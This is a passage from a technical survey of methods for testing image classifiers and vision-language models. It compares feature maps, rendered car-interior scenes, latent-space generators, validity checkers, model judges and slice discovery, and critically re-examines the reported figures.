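These totals exaggerate the difference because DeepHyperion can produce many near-copies of one misclassified image of a five. DeepJanus looks for border pairs that differ from each other. Counting map cells that contain a failure removes most of the near-copies. DeepHyperion still had more than 100 such cells for every pair of digit features. In the driving map with the largest gap, it had 53.4 on average, compared with about five for DeepJanus.

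Even this count favours DeepHyperion, because it is designed to fill cells in the map and the other tools don't use the map. But the result shows that a search that doesn't use readable features can leave many combinations of those features untested.

The maps also suggest causes of failure. For each cell, Zohdinasab and colleagues calculated the share of generated inputs that failed. They marked a cell as a likely cause if this share was above 0.8 and the lower end of its confidence interval was above 0.65. With a 95% interval, a cell where every input failed would need at least eight inputs to qualify. Thin, left-leaning fives formed one such region. The share is not the probability of failure on real handwriting, because many inputs in a cell derive from the same few digits.

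For driving, the map of the road's number of turns and sharpest bend had no such region, but a map of the car's average position in the lane and how much its steering varied did. This explains less than it seems to, because a failure means that the car leaves its lane, and cars driving near the edge are naturally more likely to do that.

### Simulated pedestrians and disagreeing simulators

NSGAII-DT (Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues, 2018) uses search to test a vision-based control system that must react to pedestrians. According to Zohdinasab and colleagues, it varies the parameters of a simulated scene, uses a decision tree to find the values that most often lead to collisions or near-collisions at high speed, and then concentrates the search on those regions. This finds dangerous scenes faster than filling a whole map, but it can miss other kinds of failure. The system may also recognise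 a pedestrian but brake too late, so a collision doesn't prove that recognition failed.

Test results can depend on the simulator. Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, cite a study that ran many pedestrian-detection tests in two commercial simulators and got inconsistent results about safety violations. They therefore run DeepHyperion's search for a lane-keeping model in two simulators, replay each simulator's roads in the other and merge the two maps. The method reports a failure only where both simulators agree.

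In the experiments, the merged map predicted failures better than either simulator did alone. The experiments checked these predictions against a third simulation, built to match a particular one-sixteenth-scale electric car, so they do not show how well the method predicts failures of a full-size car. The method also requires the two simulators to agree. If only one of them reproduces the glare of a low sun, for example, the method will discard every failure that glare causes.

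### Searching the inside of a car

Rendered scenes are particularly useful when real pictures are hard to get, for instance because a car has not been built yet. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (Sorokin and Friedl, 2026), from BMW and the Technical University of Munich, presents ISU-Test, which checks whether a vision-language model correctly describes the inside of a car.

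The input model lists the driver's sex, emotion, height, weight and shirt colour, along with the seat belt, ten possible phone positions, the lighting, a suitcase, a child seat and some small objects. These have millions of combinations, and a run tests about 600 at most. A renderer builds each scene from 3D models of the objects and an adjustable human body. Constraints rule out impossible scenes, such as a suitcase and a child in the same place.

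The vision-language model answers multiple-choice questions about the picture, and the tool compares its answers with the parameters of the scene. The score is

F = Σ wᵢ × [answer i is correct]

The weights wᵢ are 0.10 for eight features, including the seat belt and the child, and 0.05 for four others, such as emotion and a cola can, so a perfect answer scores 1. An evolutionary algorithm combines and mutates scenes to lower F while keeping the scenes different from each other.

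Sorokin and Friedl compared the search with randomly chosen scenes. In the first two columns of figures, a test fails if any answer is wrong. The last two use a threshold of 0.8, which allows a mistake on any single feature.

| Model | Any mistake: search | Any mistake: random | Threshold 0.8: search | Threshold 0.8: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 88.2% | 71.7% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 60.0% | 38.2% | 15.2% | 1.5% |
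| BMW prototype | 66.5% | 37.2% | 20.8% | 5.7% |
| BMW prototype, lighter version | 61.7% | 30.0% | 14.2% | 2.3% |
| MoonDream2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The search helps most with serious failures. The paper's headline figure, a failure rate up to ten times higher, comes from Gemini at the threshold of 0.8. When any mistake counts, random scenes already produce many failures. Sorokin and Friedl also grouped the failures by how similar the pictures were. On the question-answering task, random scenes covered almost exactly as many groups as the search, so the search found more failures but hardly any new kinds.

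In a second task, three of the models wrote free descriptions, and the tool compared these with a caption built from the scene's parameters, using several measures of text similarity. The search covered up to 3.6 times as many groups of failures on this task, but the oracle is much weaker. Sorokin and Friedl print one failing description and say that it leaves out the driver's sex and the seat belt, but the description says the driver is "buckled into the driver's seat", which means the belt is on.

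### Fifty-three scenes in a real car

To see whether the rendered pictures were a fair test, the team recreated 53 scenes in a real vehicle, with three people as drivers and a doll as the baby. This took up to six hours. They gave each rendered picture and its matching photograph to the lighter BMW prototype and compared its answers on 12 features. In 89% of cases, the two answers were both right or both wrong.

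The 89% agreement counts correct answers as well as errors, so it doesn't mean that 89% of the failures are real. The sample includes passing tests, and even a failing scene can have 11 correct answers out of 12. Suppose that, of the 636 pairs of answers, 560 were right on both pictures, 6 were wrong on both, 35 were wrong only on the rendering and 35 only on the photograph. Agreement would be 566/636, or 89%, but the useful figure for a developer is the share of errors on rendered pictures that recur in the real car, which would be only 6 of 41.

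The check also covers only one of the models, the BMW prototype, which handled emotion about equally well in rendered and real pictures. GPT-5-Chat's most common mistake, which made up over 40% of its failures, was to call a happy driver serious, and it may have trouble with rendered smiles that it would not have with real ones.

Sorokin and Friedl found it hard to make the renderings look more like photographs. Transferring the visual style of a real picture raised the agreement by only 2.6%. Image-editing models sometimes moved the driver's arms or the camera. The scene's parameters then no longer described the picture, so the tool no longer had correct answers to test against.

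### From named parameters to latent coordinates

Nobody can write an input model for every kind of photograph. An input model for pictures of dogs would need parameters for the breed, fur, posture, background and light, and a renderer that could draw them all. A generative model learns parameters from existing images. These parameters are the coordinates of its latent space, and changing them slightly produces a different picture that usually still looks natural.

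Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2020) were among the first to test classifiers this way, in *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers*. They used a variational autoencoder (VAE), in which an encoder network compresses an image into a short list of numbers and a decoder network rebuilds the image from them. For handwritten digits, 32 numbers were enough. Their version also takes a class label as input, so a tester can request an image of a seven and know that the classifier should label it as a seven.

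The simplest way to use the decoder is to choose a label and a random point in the latent space, generate the image, and keep it if the classifier's prediction differs from the label. The tool discards points too close to an earlier failure. Byun and colleagues compared this with a search for points where the classifier was uncertain. Searching for uncertainty alone would lead to strange pictures, so they added a reward for staying near the centre of the latent space, where most of the training images are. In a two-dimensional latent space, the point (3, 3) is about 3,000 times less probable than (1, 1).

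Both methods ran until they had 1,000 failures, and a person then removed images that were unrealistic or had the wrong label:

| Images and method | Images generated | Time | Valid failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, search | 3,324 | 17 min 50 s | 310 |
| Digits, random | 300,256 | 5 min 42 s | 663 |
| Clothing, search | 3,617 | 23 min 13 s | 542 |
| Clothing, random | 12,128 | 6 min 57 s | 687 |

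Random sampling was faster, and a larger share of the failures it found were valid. The search needed far fewer images, but measuring the classifier's uncertainty took much longer than reading its label. This result covers only one fitness function and one very fast generator. If each image took a second to generate, 300,000 of them would take three and a half days.

The digit results also show a weakness of random sampling. The classifier got about 0.85% of real validation digits wrong, but only about 0.33% of the generated ones produced a failure that the tool kept. A VAE tends to generate typical digits, which are easy to classify. The VAE also could not reliably produce realistic images for two harder tasks, the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 and images of an airport runway.

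### Covering combinations of latent coordinates

A tester can also spread the tests systematically over the latent space. CIT4DNN (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) does this with combinatorial testing, the technique that covers every pair of transformation levels with a small set of tests. Suppose a latent space has 32 coordinates, each divided into five intervals. There are about 2 × 10²² full combinations, far too many to test, but only 12,400 pairs of intervals from different coordinates. Each image covers 496 of these pairs, so covering them all takes at least 25 images in theory and somewhat more in practice.

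CIT4DNN aims for inputs that are both rare and varied. Intervals far from the centre produce rare images, but an image that is extreme in many coordinates at once may be unrecognisable, so the method has to restrict the combinations. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, describe CIT4DNN's constraints on the geometry of the latent space as a promising approach and recommend extending such constraints to more complex generators.

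### Three kinds of generator and 364 assessors

Maryam and colleagues compared VAEs, generative adversarial networks (GANs) and diffusion models to find out which suits which task. In a GAN, one network generates images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. Flux, the generator in RBT4DNN, is a diffusion model.

All the generators used the same search. It starts from a latent point z whose image the classifier labels correctly and makes 25 slightly different copies:

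z′ = z + δε

Here ε is random noise and δ is the step size. The search calculates fitness with the same formula as DeepHyperion, keeps the ten points with the lowest fitness, and combines and changes them to make new ones. If the best fitness stays the same, δ doubles. The search stops at the first wrong label or after 250 rounds.

The five tasks were handwritten digits, house numbers (SVHN), CIFAR-10 and two ImageNet classes, teddy bear and pizza. Maryam and colleagues generated 100 starting images per generator and task. Two people then judged each failure, with 364 assessors in all. The table shows how many failures were valid and still showed the expected class, first for a small initial step and then for one ten times larger:

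| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 2 / 36 | 5 / 42 | 6 / 12 |
| House numbers | 7 / 8 | 5 / 15 | 15 / 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 / 4 | 4 / 5 | 29 / 37 |
| Teddy bear | 9 / 9 | 23 / 23 | 39 / 46 |
| Pizza | 21 / 15 | 36 / 44 | 65 / 63 |

Diffusion models did best on photographs, and GANs did best on digits and house numbers with the larger step. According to the paper's text, diffusion preserved up to 32 times as many labels as the GAN on CIFAR-10. However, the table lists 37 images for diffusion and 5 for the GAN, which is 32 more but only about seven times as many.

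With the larger step, the search produced 1,104 failures, one from almost every usable starting image. Only 363 of them, about a third, passed both human checks, so the raw number of misclassifications is a poor measure of a generator. Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence overall that larger steps made the images less valid, but for diffusion models on house numbers, the useful failures fell from 15 to 4.

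The models in this comparison differ in training as well as architecture. The diffusion model, Stable Diffusion, had already learned from a vast collection of web images before the researchers adapted it to each task, whereas they trained the VAEs only on the dataset in question. The VAE did poorly on ImageNet, where the classifier recognised only 14 of 100 starting images as teddy bears.

Time may decide the choice between the diffusion model and the GAN. An ImageNet picture takes about 2 seconds with the diffusion model and 0.02 seconds with the GAN. Generating the pictures for pizza with the larger step therefore takes roughly ten minutes per starting image with the diffusion model and 25 seconds with the GAN, if the program generates them one after another. But the GAN took 15 days to train, while adapting the diffusion model took half an hour.

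The software behind the study is available as a tool, which Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues describe in *GIFTbench*. Through a web interface, users pick a dataset and a generator, upload a classifier and set the step size without writing code. In a demonstration with ten starting images of pizza, the GAN produced nine misclassifications. The classifier labelled several pizzas seen from above as "trifle", a layered dessert with cream and berries. The researchers note that ten images are too few for a statistical conclusion. GIFTbench handles only image classification, and a new dataset requires a new generator. Users must also check the validity of the failures themselves, and two in three may be unusable.

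### Keeping generated images typical

One way to get more valid images is to stay closer to the centre of the latent space. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, study a standard GAN setting called truncation:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

Here w is the latent point, w̄ is the average point, and ψ is between 0 and 1. Setting ψ = 1 leaves the point unchanged. Setting ψ = 0.6 moves it 40% of the way to the average, which makes each picture more typical and the set of pictures less varied.

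The main search then mixes the latent point with one from a rival class, say a four with a nine, and looks for the smallest share of the nine that changes the classifier's label. Like DeepJanus, it looks for the border, but along a line between two classes. For each setting, Merabishvili and colleagues collected 25 failures and had people check whether they were valid. On digits, 11 were valid without truncation and 20 with ψ = 0.6, while the average perceptual distance between valid images fell from 0.194 to 0.152.

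Truncation also reduced the number of starting points the search needed. Without it, the search used 504 starting points to get 11 valid failures, about 46 for each. With adaptive truncation, which lowers ψ only as far as necessary, it used 161 to get 15, about 11 for each. On CIFAR-10, adaptive truncation barely helped, and a fixed ψ of 0.5 worked best. With 25 images per setting, a difference of three or four valid images could easily be chance, so the best value of ψ remains uncertain.

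### Steering a diffusion model towards a failure

The searches described so far try many latent points and keep the best. In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) instead calculate the direction in which to change the generator. Their method, HyNeA, leaves the diffusion model's parameters unchanged and attaches a second network, the HyperNet, that can adjust the model's intermediate results. At first the HyperNet's output is multiplied by zero, so the generator produces the same image as it would without the HyperNet.

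HyNeA then runs the vision model on the finished picture and measures how far the output is from the desired failure. It uses the chain rule to calculate how each HyperNet parameter affected the result, working backwards through the vision model and every step of the diffusion process. It adjusts the parameters and generates the picture again until the vision model makes the intended mistake. This happens separately for each test image, so nobody has to supply examples of earlier failures. Working backwards through every step takes a lot of memory and requires access to the vision model's internals, whereas ISU-Test needs only a model's answers.

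HyNeA also works for object detectors. A detector can report thousands of candidate objects, so a single measure of failure across all of them would barely change if any one of them changed. The method therefore considers only the five most confident detections.

Weissl and colleagues report 20 to 100% more relevant failures than existing generators that mix or disturb latent points, in a similar running time. People rated the pictures as up to 90% more realistic. These ranges span several tasks and competing generators, so the gain is likely to vary. The method changes a picture until the vision model's output no longer matches the expected label, but a large enough change could make the output right and the label wrong.

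### Causes with names and coordinates without

When DeepHyperion finds a cluster of failures, the developer can identify the cause from the axes, such as fives that are thin and lean to the left. The fix is also fairly obvious, which is to collect or draw more such digits for training. A failure in a 16,384-dimensional latent space, the size Maryam and colleagues used for diffusion, has no such description, so somebody has to look at the pictures and notice that the misclassified pizzas were all photographed from above.

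Readable parameters take work to set up, though. ISU-Test needed models of the cabin and its contents, a human body that fits the seat and a seat belt that fits the body. It also covers only what its makers included. Its drivers wear black or white shirts, so the search cannot find failures in which a striped shirt hides the belt. A learned generator can produce striped shirts without anyone specifying them, if its training images contain some.

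An explicit input model suits the cabin of a car, because the cabin contains few kinds of object and the manufacturer already has drawings of most of them. Of the two, only a learned generator is practical for photographs of animals or food.

A tester can also combine the approaches by moving through latent space and using readable features only to sort the results. DeepHyperion's measure of boldness counts bright pixels in the finished image, so it would work just as well on a digit generated by a VAE. For photographs, the tester would first need a reliable way to measure a feature such as "seen from above".

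## Are the failures found on artificial images real?

When a tool finds a misclassified image, the cause may be a weak classifier or a picture the tool has ruined. If the tool smears a handwritten five beyond recognition, the classifier still has to return one of the ten digits, and the tool records a failure. Ordinary programs often reject invalid input, such as a negative number given to a square-root function, but an animal classifier will return an animal even for a picture of a car.

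A reported failure can be false in three ways:

- The image is not a valid test image. DeepXplore, a tool that changes pixels, brightened some handwritten digits until the picture was almost completely white.
- The image is valid, but its class has changed. If a search bends a five until people read it as a six, a classifier that answers "6" is right.
- The image is valid and has the right label, but it would never occur in use. A snow-covered road is easy to recognise, but a shuttle bus that only drives in Singapore will never meet one.

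People can spot the first two kinds by looking at the picture. RBT4DNN's false alarms about green lights resemble the second kind, because the generator had drawn a car so close that the expected answer no longer applied. To spot the third kind, the tester has to know where the model will be used.

### Five generators and 220 assessors

In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) measured how often the first two problems occur. They call an image valid if a person can confidently give it a label from the task's domain, so an edited photograph of a dog can look absurd and still be valid.

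Riccio and Tonella ran five generators on classifiers for handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and ImageNet photographs. Every search started from a single class, fives for the two digit tasks and pizza for ImageNet. Each generator produced 100 misclassified images per digit task and 20 of pizza. The 220 assessors, recruited through Mechanical Turk, chose the class they saw or answered that the image did not belong to the domain. Two assessors judged each image, and Riccio and Tonella discarded the images on which the two disagreed.

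In each cell, the first figure is the share of images that people judged valid. The second is the share of those valid images that still showed the original class.

| Generator | What it changes | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels: brightness, random patches, dark squares | 81% / 92% | 77% / 79% | 90% / 94% |
| DLFuzz | Pixels: faint noise | 100% / 99% | 96% / 50% | 100% / 95% |
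| SinVAD | A point in the latent space | 100% / 58% | 90% / 9% | 60% / 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | The first layers of a generative model | 99% / 54% | 81% / 46% | 100% / 100% |
| DeepJanus | The curves that describe a digit | 100% / 93% | 61% / 9% | – |

Checking that an artificial image is valid is not enough, because its original label may no longer be correct. People accepted 90% of SinVAD's images as house numbers, but only 9% of those were still fives, because the search had mostly turned the fives into other digits. Of the 74 images on which the assessors agreed, only six were valid fives that the classifier got wrong.

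DLFuzz did best on handwritten digits, but it adds noise that, according to Riccio and Tonella, rarely occurs unless the camera malfunctions. They therefore consider tools that change pixels more relevant to security testing.

The result for DLFuzz on house numbers is odd, because faint noise can hardly turn a five into another digit, yet half of the valid images no longer counted as fives. Some of the originals were probably already hard to read, since these are small, blurry photographs that sometimes include neighbouring digits. The surveys had no general baseline of unaltered house numbers, so the effect of hard-to-read originals cannot be separated from the effect of the generators. The assessors also disagreed on between 24% and 32% of each generator's house numbers, and on half of SinVAD's pizzas, so the percentages describe the clearer images.

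### How an automatic checker works

Human judgement is slow, so researchers have built automatic validity checkers. Both checkers in the study use a VAE trained on the same images as the classifier. The reconstruction error, the difference between an image x and the copy that the encoder E and decoder D make of it, is

error(x) = ‖x − D(E(x))‖²

A VAE trained only on digits should rebuild a digit well and a shoe badly, so the checker rejects an image if its reconstruction error is above a threshold.

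SelfOracle sets the threshold using only the training images. It fits a statistical curve to their errors, and the tester chooses what share of normal images the checker may wrongly reject. Riccio and Tonella chose 0.01%.

The other checker, DAIV, comes from *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021). Its decoder returns a probability distribution for the pixels instead of a single picture. The checker calculates how probable the image is under that distribution and rejects it if the value is below a threshold. To set the threshold, the tester needs valid images and images that are certainly invalid, such as pictures of clothing for a digit classifier, and picks the value that best separates the two sets.

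Riccio and Tonella report 78% agreement with people overall and call it a good match. But people had accepted most of the images, so a checker that accepted everything would also agree with them most of the time. The last row follows from the study's own counts:

| Checker | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAIV | 67% | 70% | 87% |
| SelfOracle | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| Accepting every image | 96% | 81% | 87% |

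Neither checker beat this simple rule on any task. Of the 95 images that people rejected, DAIV also rejected 40 and SelfOracle 29. DAIV rejected 216 images that people had accepted, and SelfOracle rejected 107. Both checkers accepted all 18 DeepXplore digits that people had rejected.

### Why checkers reject good images

Riccio and Tonella explain that people judge an image by what it means, whereas the checkers compare it with the training images. Every MNIST digit has a pure black background, so adding a little grey noise makes a digit differ from the training images even though people can still read it. DeepJanus draws house numbers as black-and-white outlines. People recognised many of these, but the checkers rejected nearly all because the training images are colour photographs.

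A VAE trained on ImageNet has the opposite problem. The photographs are so varied that it learns to rebuild almost any texture, so both checkers accepted every pizza image, including those that people saw as a meaningless patchwork. The probability that a generative model assigns to an image can also mislead. Dola and colleagues point out that a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, can assign a higher probability to images of house numbers than to images like those it was trained on.

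A checker can also reject real photographs of rare scenes. Suppose a tester trains one on 100,000 road scenes, 500 of them in snow, and allows it to reject 1% of them. If the checker rebuilds snow scenes least accurately, it can reject all 500 and still stay within its allowance of 1,000. A reliability test needs those rare images. *DiffGAN* (2024), which presents another test generator, acknowledges that its validity threshold may remove some valid images.

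Several measures work better than one. In *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) studied photographs of power equipment in South Korea that a company had altered to show Canadian fog, rain and snow. Two people looked for distortions and invented objects, and the company's experts then checked that, for example, a cracked insulator still looked cracked. Of the 6,493 altered images, 54.2% passed. One rejected image had a white-out that hid the equipment, and another had snowflakes in implausible places.

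Their tool, HiL-TV, feeds 13 measures of the difference between the original and the altered image into a classifier, and passes the uncertain cases to a person. It reached 96% accuracy when people labelled 19.5% of the images, and 99% when they labelled 43%. Both figures count every human label as correct. In the first case, accuracy on the images the tool classified alone works out at about 95%. On small CIFAR-10 pictures from the experiment by Hu and colleagues, people had to label 48.8% of the images for the tool to reach 96%.

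### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model can judge what a picture shows, which a VAE cannot. *VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) uses a vision-language model as a judge to check failures of models that answer questions about images or match images with text. It alters the image, the text or both. The judge is first given the original with its correct answer and the altered version, but not the tested model's output, and determines whether the answer still holds, has changed, or no longer makes sense. In a separate step, it determines whether the tested model's output is wrong.

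The judge confirmed 81.7% of 148,314 apparent failures. In another 14.8%, the correct answer had changed, and in 2.1% the input was invalid or the judge abstained. The remaining outputs were right but worded differently from the reference. When VLTest had altered only the image, the judge confirmed between 86% and 92% of the apparent failures.

Nine graduate students then checked samples of these decisions. Depending on the task and the kind of failure, they agreed with 88.8% to 94.6% of the confirmed failures and 85% to 95% of the rejections. These figures suggest that nearly a quarter of the apparent failures were false and that the judge's filtering reduced that share to roughly 5 to 11%. The margins of error are wide because the samples had at most 40 failures per group.

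Studies that grade image generators also provide evidence. They show that a judge's agreement with people depends heavily on which model is used, as well as on the procedure. In *Order Is Not Layout* (2026), four vision-language models graded the same 2,400 generated images, and their agreement with experts ranged from 0.47 to 0.81, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *GenOlympiad* (2026) includes 117 questions that require the judge to base its answer on specific evidence. The judge agreed with people on 68.4% of these questions when simply asked, and on 91.5% with an added step that grounded its answer in that evidence.

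In *ImagenWorld* (2026), a judge's ratings were closest to people's ratings on whether a picture fitted its prompt. The judge rated pictures too highly when they had visual flaws such as unreadable text and glitches at the edges of objects. This suggests that such judges are better at checking label preservation than at detecting visual flaws. None of these three studies chose pictures because a vision model had got them wrong. Images that fool one vision model may also fool the judge, so judges could agree with people less often on test failures. Duan and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing a judge from a different family than the models under test.

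### Counting only the real failures

Suppose tool A reports 200 failures in 1,000 tests. People judge 70% of the failing images valid, and 80% of those keep their label:

200 × 0.70 × 0.80 = 112

Tool B reports only 150 failures in 1,000 tests, but 96% of the images are valid and 90% of those keep their label:

150 × 0.96 × 0.90 ≈ 130

Tool A reports 50 more failures than the other tool but has 18 fewer confirmed ones. A developer who relied on its raw count would also put the model's failure rate at 20%, when the confirmed rate is 11.2%. Some of the 112 confirmed failures may still show scenes that never occur in use.

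A tester who checks only a sample may not be able to rank the tools. If people look at 50 of tool A's 200 failures and confirm 28, the estimate is again 112, but the true number could be anywhere from about 90 to 135, a range that includes tool B's 130.

The correction can be very large. On house numbers, about 60% of DeepXplore's failures were real according to both human checks, compared with 8% of SinVAD's. SinVAD would have to report more than seven times as many failures as DeepXplore to find the same number of real ones. The raw counts of Maryam and colleagues needed a similarly large correction.

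### Faults, naturalness, diversity and speed

Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, give a real example of a misleading ranking. They compared four generators:

- DeepHunter makes many altered copies of an image and uses neuron coverage to decide which to pursue.
- DeepFault looks for neurons that are active when the classifier makes mistakes, then changes pixels to activate them more.
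- AdvGAN trains a GAN to produce misleading changes in a single step.
- SinVAD searches the latent space of a VAE.

Each experiment started from 100 images that the classifier got right, and the researchers repeated it ten times. Each cell lists the figures for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, in that order.

| Generator | Originals with at least one failure | Distance from the original | Variation in strength of change | Seconds per image |
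|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepHunter | 71% / 72% / 34% | 0.45 / 0.23 / 0.22 | 0.64 / 1.81 / 4.56 | 2 / 46 / 1,080 |
| DeepFault | 1% / 90% / 43% | 0.17 / 0.61 / 0.44 | 0.02 / 0.51 / 0.30 | 0.2 / 1 / 743 |
| AdvGAN | 99% / 84% / 32% | 0.12 / 0.29 / 0.30 | 0.52 / 0.72 / 0.10 | 16 / 25 / 60 |
| SinVAD | 89% / 52% / 100% | 0.29 / 0.56 / 0.94 | 1.45 / 4.93 / 0 | 58 / 87 / 540 |

SinVAD came first on ImageNet with a perfect score because its VAE could not handle the larger photographs and produced invalid images, some plain black. Riccio and Tonella got usable images of pizza from SinVAD because they had replaced its VAE with BigGAN, a stronger generator, so a result for one version of a tool may not hold for another.

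Mzoughi and colleagues found that stronger changes cause more errors but make the images look less natural. The ImageNet figures broadly fit this trade-off, but the MNIST figures do not, because AdvGAN found the most faults there and also stayed closest to the originals. Speed also involves a trade-off. AdvGAN was by far the fastest on ImageNet but found the fewest faults, while DeepHunter stayed closest to the originals but took 18 minutes per image.

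Two of the measures, naturalness and diversity, are indirect. Mzoughi and colleagues measured naturalness as perceptual distance from the original image, without human judges. A convincing but completely new photograph of a pizza would therefore score badly, while the original image with faint artificial noise added would score well. They measured diversity as the variation in how strongly a tool changes its images, so a tool that makes very different changes of equal strength would appear to have no diversity.

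The share of originals with a failure also doesn't show how much work was wasted on images that caused no failure. DeepHunter found a failure for 72% of the CIFAR-10 originals, but only 6% of the images it generated were misclassified.

### Should tests leave the training distribution?

Dola and colleagues argue that tests should stay within the training distribution. A classifier learns from examples, and nobody can guarantee its accuracy on images unlike them. Failures on such images cost developers time and may put them off using the tools at all. Dola and colleagues therefore add the VAE's estimate of probability to the quantity that the search maximises:

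objective = original goal + λ × probability of the image

The weight λ sets how strongly the search prefers typical images. Adding this term to DeepXplore cut the average time to produce a valid test from 4.7 to 1.7 minutes.

They support their case with results from DAIV, which classified an average of 42% of the tests from three existing tools as invalid. But when Riccio and Tonella compared DAIV's classifications with people's on handwritten digits from DeepXplore, one of the three tools, the two matched on only 11% of the images. The true share of invalid tests could be much lower.

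The opposing argument is that the purpose of a reliability test is to try a model on unusual images. Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, point out that developers often have to evaluate a safety-critical system before they can collect data from its use, and that dangerous conditions are rare even in large collections. The company in the study by Ghobari and colleagues faced this problem when it wanted to know whether a model trained on Korean photographs would work in a Canadian winter. It could not have found out by testing only on images from the training distribution.

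The definition of reliability refers to stated conditions, not training data, which settles much of this dispute. If the company sells the model for use in Canada, a failure in snow counts even if the training set contains no snow. The same failure doesn't count for the shuttle bus in Singapore, even if its developers trained the model on snowy Swiss roads.

Dola and colleagues still have a practical point, since images far from the training data are harder to validate. Developers whose photographs contain no snow have nothing to compare artificial snow with. Ruck and colleagues used three vision-language models to judge artificial fog, rain, snow and night in driving scenes. The judges accepted images from the best generative model about 3.6 times as often as those from the best set of hand-written filters. They also rejected some real photographs of bad weather, and in most conditions they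 accepted images from the leading generators at least as often as real photographs. The judges may be more likely to accept weather that looks typical, and Ruck and colleagues have not yet compared the judges' decisions with people's.

*Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) addresses the third kind of false failure more directly. It uses two vision-language models to judge whether a human driver would plausibly encounter "this exact scene". The models can reject a floating kerb as implausible, but they cannot determine how often a particular bus route gets snow. The tester needs weather records for that. If a scene can be staged, the tester needs a real photograph of it, like those Sorokin and Friedl took in their test car.

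## How are groups of failures found in existing images?

Real photographs don't need to be checked for whether a camera could have taken them. The tester already has labelled images and the model's errors on them, and needs to find out what the errors have in common. In the night-scene example, 120 of the classifier's 500 errors came from 2% of the images, but a tester would notice this only if they thought to separate night scenes from day scenes.

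### Properties known in advance

The simplest method is to list properties that could matter, such as the lighting, the camera, the place or a person's skin tone, and calculate the accuracy for each slice. The lowest result is the worst-slice accuracy, which most papers call worst-group accuracy:

worst-slice accuracy = min over all slices S of accuracy(S)

A common test set for this is Waterbirds, which has four slices: land birds and water birds, each shown against land or water. If a classifier's accuracies on them are 98%, 96%, 88% and 71%, its worst-slice accuracy is 71%, however rare that slice is. This figure depends on the choice of slices, so a tester who only separates land birds from water birds may never see the 71%.

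Medical testers have good reason to include skin tone as a property. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which leading skin disease models did noticeably worse on darker skin, which was rare in their training images.

Most image collections do not record such properties. In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025), safety experts choose the properties and CLIP assigns them to the images. CLIP is a model that converts images and texts into lists of coordinates, called embeddings, so that a photograph is close to a sentence that describes it. A search program then looks for combinations of properties with high error rates.

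CLIP makes mistakes, especially with distant, dark or half-hidden pedestrians, and these blur the difference between slices. Gannamaneni and colleagues correct for this. If the labelling errors are independent of the tested model's errors, the true error rate of a slice is

e = [e₁ × q₀ − e₀ × (1 − q₁)] / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

Here e₁ and e₀ are the error rates on images that CLIP labelled as having and not having the property, and q₁ and q₀ are the shares of those labels that are right. Suppose a detector misses 30% of the pedestrians labelled "half-hidden" and 7% of the others, and that 70% of the first label and 95% of the second are right. The true error rate for half-hidden pedestrians is then

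(0.30 × 0.95 − 0.07 × 0.30) / 0.65 ≈ 41%

The tester has to check a sample of labels by hand to estimate q₁ and q₀. The independence assumption is also doubtful, because a pedestrian in deep shadow is hard for both CLIP and the detector to recognize. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that the assumption does not always hold.

### Letting a program find the slices

A list of properties cannot reveal a weakness that nobody thought of. Slice discovery methods look for groups of errors without such a list. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) was the first to describe the groups in words as well. Take a classifier that has learned to recognise birds partly by the sky behind them, and therefore reports birds in pictures of empty sky. Domino would look for this weakness as follows:

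1. Embed: CLIP converts every labelled image into coordinates, so pictures of sky lie close together.
2. Slice: a clustering algorithm groups images that have similar content, the same correct label and the same prediction. Pictures of empty sky that the classifier labels "bird" can form one group.
3. Describe: the program averages the coordinates of the group and subtracts the average for its class, here "no bird". What remains is the direction in which the group differs from its class. From a list of thousands of phrases, the program picks the one whose coordinates match this direction best, ideally "sky".
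4. Confirm: the tester applies the grouping to fresh images and checks whether the classifier also does worse on those.

The clustering step treats the data as a mixture of slices. For an image with coordinates z, correct label y and prediction ŷ, the contribution of slice j is

P(j) × P(z | j) × [P(y | j) × P(ŷ | j)]^γ

The exponent γ sets how much the labels and predictions count compared with the content. At γ = 0, the algorithm ignores errors and groups similar pictures. If γ is very large, it groups images by type of error, even if they have nothing else in common.

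Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases they built with known weak slices, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Some slices were rare in the training data, some lacked a cue that usually accompanied the class, and some had many wrong labels. Domino found 36% of the slices, about 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, the phrase it ranked first to describe a slice was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the kind of slice.

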